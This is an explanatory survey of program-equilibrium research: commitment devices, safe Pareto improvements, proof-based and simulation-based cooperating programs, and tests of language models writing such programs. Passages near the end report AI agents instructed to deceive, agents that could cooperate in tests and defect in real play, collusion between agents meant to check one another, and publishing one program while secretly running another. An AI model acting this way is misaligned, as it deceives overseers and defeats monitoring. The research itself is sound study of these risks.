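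In general, each device discloses its owner's information to the other devices that match the agreed set and plays its part in the agreed outcome. If one player submits a different device, the remaining devices share information only among themselves and punish the deviator. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that players can reach every feasible and individually rational payoff this way, including the efficient ones.

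If the devices are programs, reading one may itself reveal the information its owner wanted to disclose conditionally. One remedy they suggest is for AI agents to place copies of themselves in a sealed environment, where the copies read each other's code and report only the resulting decisions. The environment erases everything if a copy tries to send out more.

### When the commitments don't fit together

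Commitment devices share a weakness with Tennenholtz's programs, in that players who aim for different outcomes end up punishing each other. In fight-or-relinquish, if Alice's device specifies a lottery that favours her and Bob's specifies one that favours him, both fight and each gets 2.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria require a high degree of coordination. They compare the players to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with a large stack of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They expect the two to coordinate by talking first. That is plausible when the only danger is confusion, but Alice can also use the conversation to announce that she will sign only the contract she likes best.

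Players who can see each other's code can still fail to coordinate. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two people, Alice and Bob, whose AI assistants arrange a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to Alice and 1 to Bob, the second is worth 1 to Alice and 3 to Bob, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and both get 0. Suppose each person expects the other to send a program that asks for its owner's favourite slot but gives way to any program that always insists on its own. The best reply is a program that always insists, so both people send one, and because both expectations were wrong, they never meet.

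Timing can cause the same failure. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, describes a hypothetical case in which two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If verifying what the other has done takes time, both may lock in the demand before either finds out. Each could promise to back down if it discovers a clash, but an opponent who sees that promise has a reason to demand more.

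GEB had published an earlier attempt to narrow down the outcome of bargaining, *Bargaining with imperfect commitment* (Kambe, 1999). In its model, two people bargain over a division, and each may turn out to be stubborn, meaning unable to change an initial demand or accept less. When the probability of stubbornness is small, only a small set of equilibria remains, and the bargainers may agree at once. The bargainer who is more patient, or more likely to be stubborn, has more bargaining power. A working paper of the same title, Kambe (1994), adds that the exact bargaining procedure hardly matters if offers are frequent. The model picks out a division, but does so by rewarding stubbornness, and two stubborn people with incompatible demands will never agree.

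### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach is to reduce the harm when bargaining fails, without trying to settle the dispute itself. In 2016 Caspar Oesterheld proposed that an agent could adopt a new, relatively unimportant goal, so that others would threaten that goal instead of what the agent originally cared about. Tobias Baumann named these "surrogate goals" in a blog post the next year, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

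Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021) turned the idea into a general theory. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. It is safe if this holds however the players would have played the original game.

In their Demand Game, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each can demand it or refrain, with or without an army.

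| | Army, demand | Army, refrain | No army, demand | No army, refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Army, refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **No army, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **No army, refrain** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Having an army is always better than having none, so the game reduces to the four cells at the top left, and it may end in war. The countries' parliaments leave the decision to expert commissions. The parliaments don't know what the commissions will do and can't assign probabilities to it, so they can't tell whether any particular compromise would be better than the result they would otherwise get.

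But the parliaments can give the commissions new instructions. Neither may raise an army, and if both demand the desert unarmed, each commission is scored −3, as if they had gone to war. The commissions now face the same four pairs of scores as before, so if they would have demanded the desert with an army, they should now demand it without one. Whenever both would have gone to war, the countries now get 1 each instead of −3. In every other case they get what they would have got before.

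The parliaments can see that the new instructions help without knowing any probabilities, but an example shows the size of the gain. In the only equilibrium in which both countries act alike, each demands with probability one quarter and has an expected payoff of 0.75. War then happens one time in sixteen, and avoiding it is worth 4 to each country, so the new instructions raise each country's expected payoff by 0.25, to 1.

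Each parliament must make its instruction conditional on the other's, or the other could send an army against an unarmed neighbour. A program can do this by playing the new game if the other program is analogous and demanding with an army otherwise. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that every safe Pareto improvement has a program equilibrium that carries it out, as long as the original way of playing gives every player at least the threat point.

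Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the commissions never choose an action that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that removing such actions doesn't otherwise change how the commissions play. They also assume that the commissions play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. This second assumption is easier to doubt, because people often coordinate by picking whatever stands out, and names affect what stands out. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that matters should be part of the description of the game. The commissions must also care about the pretend loss as much as they would about a real war, or they may demand more often.

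### Would the players agree to one?

An improvement that helps both sides can still be unattractive to one of them beforehand. If Alice is known to accept harmless clashes, Bob may demand more, since a clash will harm him less. Alice might therefore take part only if Bob demands what he would have demanded without her participation. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats this as an open area of research. Its agenda also describes a gap that Oesterheld himself pointed out: showing that a new instruction beats the default doesn't show that it beats every other instruction a player could give.

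DiGiovanni and colleagues dropped the assumption that players can't assign probabilities and asked when players would choose such an arrangement for themselves. Each of their renegotiating programs contains a default program and a list of improvements it would accept. Two such programs first compute the outcome of running their defaults against each other. If that outcome is wasteful and both propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise, they follow their defaults. In the scheduling example, two programs whose defaults choose different slots could fall back on the third, and both people would get 1 instead of 0.

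A player who expects nobody to punish a willingness to renegotiate has nothing to lose by using such a program. But several improvements may be possible, and the players can also disagree about which to choose. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Under similar assumptions about beliefs, each player should be willing to renegotiate at least to the point where everyone gets their lowest payoff from any efficient outcome. In the scheduling example, that is 1 each. Alice can safely offer the third slot because it gives Bob no more than he would get by conceding the first slot to her, so the offer doesn't reward him for holding out. Nothing guarantees the players more than this minimum, even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

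These results assume that the players commit simultaneously and can verify exactly how each other's programs would have behaved in other circumstances. The 2026 agenda lists both as assumptions to relax. It also reports that one of the algorithms can be exploited because it offers its fallback unconditionally, though this flaw looks easy to fix.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) widens the range of games in which a safe improvement exists by letting players make payments and sell a stake in their own conflict. One example is a version of Chicken, in which two players each dare or swerve. If both dare, each gets −9. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. The payoffs add up to −18 when both dare and 6 otherwise.

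The players first write "dare" or "swerve" on paper. If both write "dare", they choose an outcome worth 6 in total instead of crashing, and pay 24 to an outsider who has bought the right to that money. This leaves each of them with −9, the same as in a crash. Their incentives are unchanged, so they should write what they would otherwise have done, and they keep what the outsider paid for the right. In the equilibrium where each dares one time in six, the right is worth 24 × 1/36 = 2/3. If the outsider pays that much, the players' expected total rises from 5⅓ to 6, the highest total possible in the game.

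The sale must not affect how the players act, so they can't make other commitments beforehand, the buyer can't influence them, and the price has to stay hidden until the game ends.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games at each of seven sizes, from three to nine actions per player. In these games, letting players make payments based on what they had written made safe improvements much more common and more valuable than earlier methods did. Payments also tended to make it harder for players to agree on which improvement to adopt, because payments can shift gains from one player to the other.

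## Cooperation between different programs, and tests with AI models, 2013 to 2026

Tennenholtz's program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so later researchers designed programs that respond to what another program does, however it is written. They published this work in journals other than GEB, at AI conferences and on the preprint site arXiv. For example, *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013) develops a version of program equilibrium based on reasoning about programs. It appeared in the *International Journal of Game Theory*, the Game Theory Society's other official journal.

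### Programs that search for a proof

One way to find out what a program will do is to prove it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, 2014), a preprint by Mihaly Barasz and five co-authors, built on an unpublished idea of Vladimir Slepnev's:

*Search for a proof that the other program cooperates with this one. If there is one, cooperate; otherwise defect.*

In a 2022 preprint, Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell named this program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its proofs start from the standard axioms of arithmetic, which can express statements about programs once each program is assigned a number. DUPOC defects against a program that always defects because the axioms, if sound, cannot prove the false statement that its opponent cooperates.

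Suppose Alice and Bob both submit such a program. Alice's cooperates only if it finds a proof that Bob's cooperates, and Bob's cooperates only if it finds a proof that Alice's does. Perhaps surprisingly, both searches succeed. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. According to Löb's theorem, if the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P is true", they also prove P itself. To apply the theorem here, let P be the statement that both programs cooperate.

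1. Suppose that P is provable. Then there is a proof that Bob's program cooperates, so Alice's program finds it and cooperates.
2. There is also a proof that Alice's program cooperates, so Bob's program finds it and cooperates.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. This follows from the code of the two programs, so the axioms can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove P, with no "if".
5. Both searches therefore find a proof, and both programs cooperate.

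The two programs can be in different languages, as long as each does what the description says.

The theorem has a short proof, which uses a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then P". Suppose that L is provable. The axioms can then prove that L is provable, because checking a proof is mechanical, and combining this with L gives a proof of P. By the theorem's assumption, if P is provable then P is true. So if L is provable, P is true, which is what L means. This argument therefore proves L, so L is provable and P follows.

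DUPOC cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate, so a player who faces it can't get 5 by defecting. The most that player can get by switching to another program is 3, so two DUPOCs form a program equilibrium.

No algorithm can decide in general whether a proof exists, so a real program has to limit the length of the proofs it considers. In 2019 Critch published a version of Löb's theorem for limited proofs in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. Two DUPOCs with the same limit cooperate if the limit is high enough. Barasz and his co-authors had studied a wider family of programs with unlimited searches. To cooperate, one of these programs, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that the other program defects against unconditional defectors, so it can exploit programs that cooperate with everyone. In 2021 the group added a note that nobody had yet proved versions of their results for limited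 searches.

### Programs that run each other

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) appeared in *Theory and Decision*, which had published Howard's paper thirty years earlier. Its program needs no logic:

*With a small probability* e*, cooperate. Otherwise, run the other program against this one and do what it does.*

If two such programs meet, each may run the other, which may run the first again, but every run has a chance *e* of ending the chain. With *e* = 0.1, the chain lasts ten runs on average and exceeds a hundred runs about once in 38,000 games. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that ran it copies its action, and so on back to the start, so both players cooperate. Oesterheld compared the program to tit-for-tat, with the simulation in place of the previous round. He also showed how to similarly turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs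 for a single game.

With the payoffs used earlier, if *e* = 0.1 and Alice submits a program that always defects, Bob's program cooperates one time in ten and otherwise defects. She averages 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, instead of the 3 she would get by cooperating.

She could also defect only sometimes. Suppose her program defects with probability *x*. Bob's program sees a defection in its simulation with the same probability, but the simulation and the real game use separate random draws. His program therefore defects with probability (1 − *e*)*x*, and Alice can expect

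3 + *x*[2 − 3(1 − *e*)] − (1 − *e*)*x*².

For a program that always defects, this equals 1 + 4*e*, which is below 3 as long as *e* is below one half. Occasional defection sets a stricter limit on *e*. When Alice rarely defects, she almost always gains 2 by defecting, and she almost always loses 3 when punished, because she is usually cooperating at the time. Each defection leads to an average of 1 − *e* punishments, so she gains overall if *e* is above one third. At *e* = 0.4, always defecting gives her 2.6, but defecting one time in ten gives her 3.014. So two of these programs form an equilibrium only if *e* is at most one third. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* gives a limit of two thirds, which the same calculation produces for its game, where defecting against a cooperator gives 4 instead of 5.

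The *Note*, also by Oesterheld, shows that his program and DUPOC cooperate with each other. If DUPOC cooperates, his program is certain to cooperate too, either outright or by copying. DUPOC cooperates if there is a proof that his program cooperates, so if this is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate. PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with Oesterheld's program, which sometimes cooperates with unconditional defectors. It has to accept a program that defects against them with probability 1 − *e*. None of these programs cooperates with Tennenholtz's.

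People who work on these programs call them robust, but the term has no agreed definition. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld said that a game theorist who came to his conference poster found this strange. It is also unclear how tolerant a program should be. Oesterheld doesn't know, for example, how much it should punish another program that cooperates only 95% of the time.

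### What simulation can and cannot reach

With three players, Oesterheld's program may never finish. If each program runs both of the others, the chain of simulations branches, and with *e* = 0.1 the chance that it ever ends is at most one in nine. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer solved this in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, presented at the 2025 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Their programs first draw a random time step. A program on the first step acts at once, while one on a later step runs the others with random numbers that put them on earlier steps, so the process always ends. The programs must also store and reuse the results of their simulations, or the expected running time can be infinite.

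If all the programs can read the same random numbers, they can reach every payoff above the threat point that is feasible with a correlated strategy. Without shared random numbers, they can't reach some payoffs that Tennenholtz's programs can. Cooper and her co-authors give the example of three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If the first pirate defects and the others cooperate, he gets 14 and they get nothing. The other two can hold him to 9 by both hiring a lawyer, who enforces an equal split and takes a fee. The first pirate still gets 14 if only one of the others hires a lawyer or if both defect.

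The other two pirates therefore have to react together to the same defection. Text matching makes this easy, because both of their programs immediately detect that the first pirate's program is different. But if they simulate his program with separate random numbers, they may get different results. He can then average more than 10.6 by defecting three times in four. Cooper and her co-authors proved that programs that learn about each other only through simulation cannot sustain 10 each in this game unless they can punish by refusing to halt.

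Simulation can also fall short with two players. Suppose Alice has 3 and can keep it or send it to Bob, which doubles it to 6. Bob can keep all 6 or return 4. If Alice's program runs Bob's once and sends the money only if he returns 4 in that run, he can keep everything with probability 0.25 and average 0.75 × (0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6) = 2.25, which is more than the 2 he gets by being fair. If her program runs his twice and sends the money only if he is fair both times, cheating at that rate earns him about 1.69, and no other rate earns him more than 2. Running Bob's program twice works because his program can return the money without running Alice's. If both players use the time-step programs without shared random numbers, they can't sustain the outcome where Alice sends the money and Bob returns 4.

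### Programs written by language models

Until recently, people wrote the programs for these games by hand. As Oesterheld remembers it, many entries in an early online tournament searched their opponents' code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), a paper at the AI conference NeurIPS, tested whether large language models can read and write such programs. For the reading test, the researchers took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public software library. Models read a strategy's code and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. To stop models from relying on names such as "tit-for-tat", the researchers also prepared one version of the code without comments or meaningful class names and another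 with every name scrambled. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | Original code | Class names masked | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

These models are now old, and current ones would probably do better. But the test is easier than a program game, because the models don't have to predict how a program will respond to their own code.

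In the writing test, pairs of agents based on the model Kimi K2 played ten stages. In each stage, both agents wrote Python programs that played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against each other, with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Before writing, each agent could read the program its opponent had used in the previous stage. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times. They did the same with the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of their colour.

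The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, but they didn't score much better than them. Programs inspected each other's code much less after the first stage, but the agents kept reacting to what they had read. A language model acting as judge rated only 9.9% of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved towards variants of tit-for-tat, which work because the game is repeated. So the cooperation in this experiment seems to come more from repeated play than from programs reading each other.

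Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average scores to simulate a population in which the more successful kinds of agent spread. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. They describe such end states as approximate program equilibria. This overstates the result, because the simulation compares only three kinds of agent and a program equilibrium has to withstand every possible program.

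*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, a December 2025 technical report by Lin, Zhu and colleagues, used language models to write and revise policies as ordinary code. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and in most machine learning it is a neural network. Here, the model reads the opponent's code, writes a program in response, and revises it based on its score and on tests of whether the code runs. Lin and colleagues report that this method solved several standard coordination games and a cooperative foraging task on a grid. The players in these games mostly want the same thing, so the results don't show how well the method would work against an opponent who gains by cheating.

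### Machine-checked proofs and partial transparency

It is easy to make mistakes about programs that reason about each other. In November 2026 Duclaux and colleagues published a version of the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI models wrote most of its 159,000 lines, in about two months. The Lean version covers programs with limited proof searches and includes a proof of the limited version of Löb's theorem. It also exposed an error in the preprint by Critch, Dennis and Russell, who had expected one of their programs to cooperate with unconditional cooperators, when in fact it defects against everyone if its search limit is large enough.

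Duclaux and colleagues also worked out what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell had left this problem open. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and turns every valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. If both programs cooperated, the swap would imply that both defect, which is a contradiction. Mutual defection is impossible for the same reason, so one program must cooperate while the other defects. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. The swap also implies that two CUPODs defect against each other, for the same reason that two DUPOCs cooperate.

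The outcomes of 9 of the 78 pairings in the main set of twelve programs remain undecided. In these pairings, one program needs a proof that another program's search will fail, and nobody knows whether such a proof can be short enough to find. The same question determines whether two PrudentBots with limited searches cooperate.

The other part of the paper deals with partial transparency, which runs from 0, where a program has no information about its opponent, to 1, where it has the opponent's exact identity. Duclaux and colleagues took eight programs, including DUPOC and CUPOD, and gave each one only a set of probabilities for which of the eight it was facing. A program cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with have a large enough combined probability, and the probability required is called its level of caution. The researchers varied transparency in steps of 0.01, computed the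 equilibria at each step, and simulated populations in which higher-scoring programs spread.

More transparency led to more cooperation, usually in a sudden jump. With a required probability of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. With a required probability of 0.5, the jump came at a transparency of 0.14 if the programs received information about their opponents' behaviour and at 0.07 if they received information about the code. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency.

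The jump is probably so sharp because there are only eight programs and each follows an all-or-nothing rule. The results also depend on an assumed answer to the open question about short proofs. If the opposite answer is correct, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but there is no single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues regard this cooperation as harmful when the agents are supposed to check one another, because it amounts to collusion.

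### From programs to deployed AI agents

Most of these results assume that players can read each other's programs, but an AI agent's behaviour depends on a neural network with a vast number of numerical weights. Lin and colleagues argue that feeding one network's weights into another would take far too much computation and that the weights have no clear meaning. It may also be impossible to prove anything about what a large network will do, according to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

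Simulation avoids this problem because one can run a network without understanding it. But the other side has to provide a copy or answer test questions, and the agent must not be able to tell a test from the real game. Otherwise, it may cooperate in every test and defect in the real game. Duclaux and colleagues point out that people who test AI systems already face this difficulty.

An agent could instead hand its decision to a short, readable program. Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that uses an AI system to decide how much to donate to other charities and publishes the system's source code. The other charities can read the code, but they also need to know that the charity actually runs it. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, for example by publishing one program and secretly running another,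 then program equilibria without randomising produce only outcomes that were already equilibria of the base game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.
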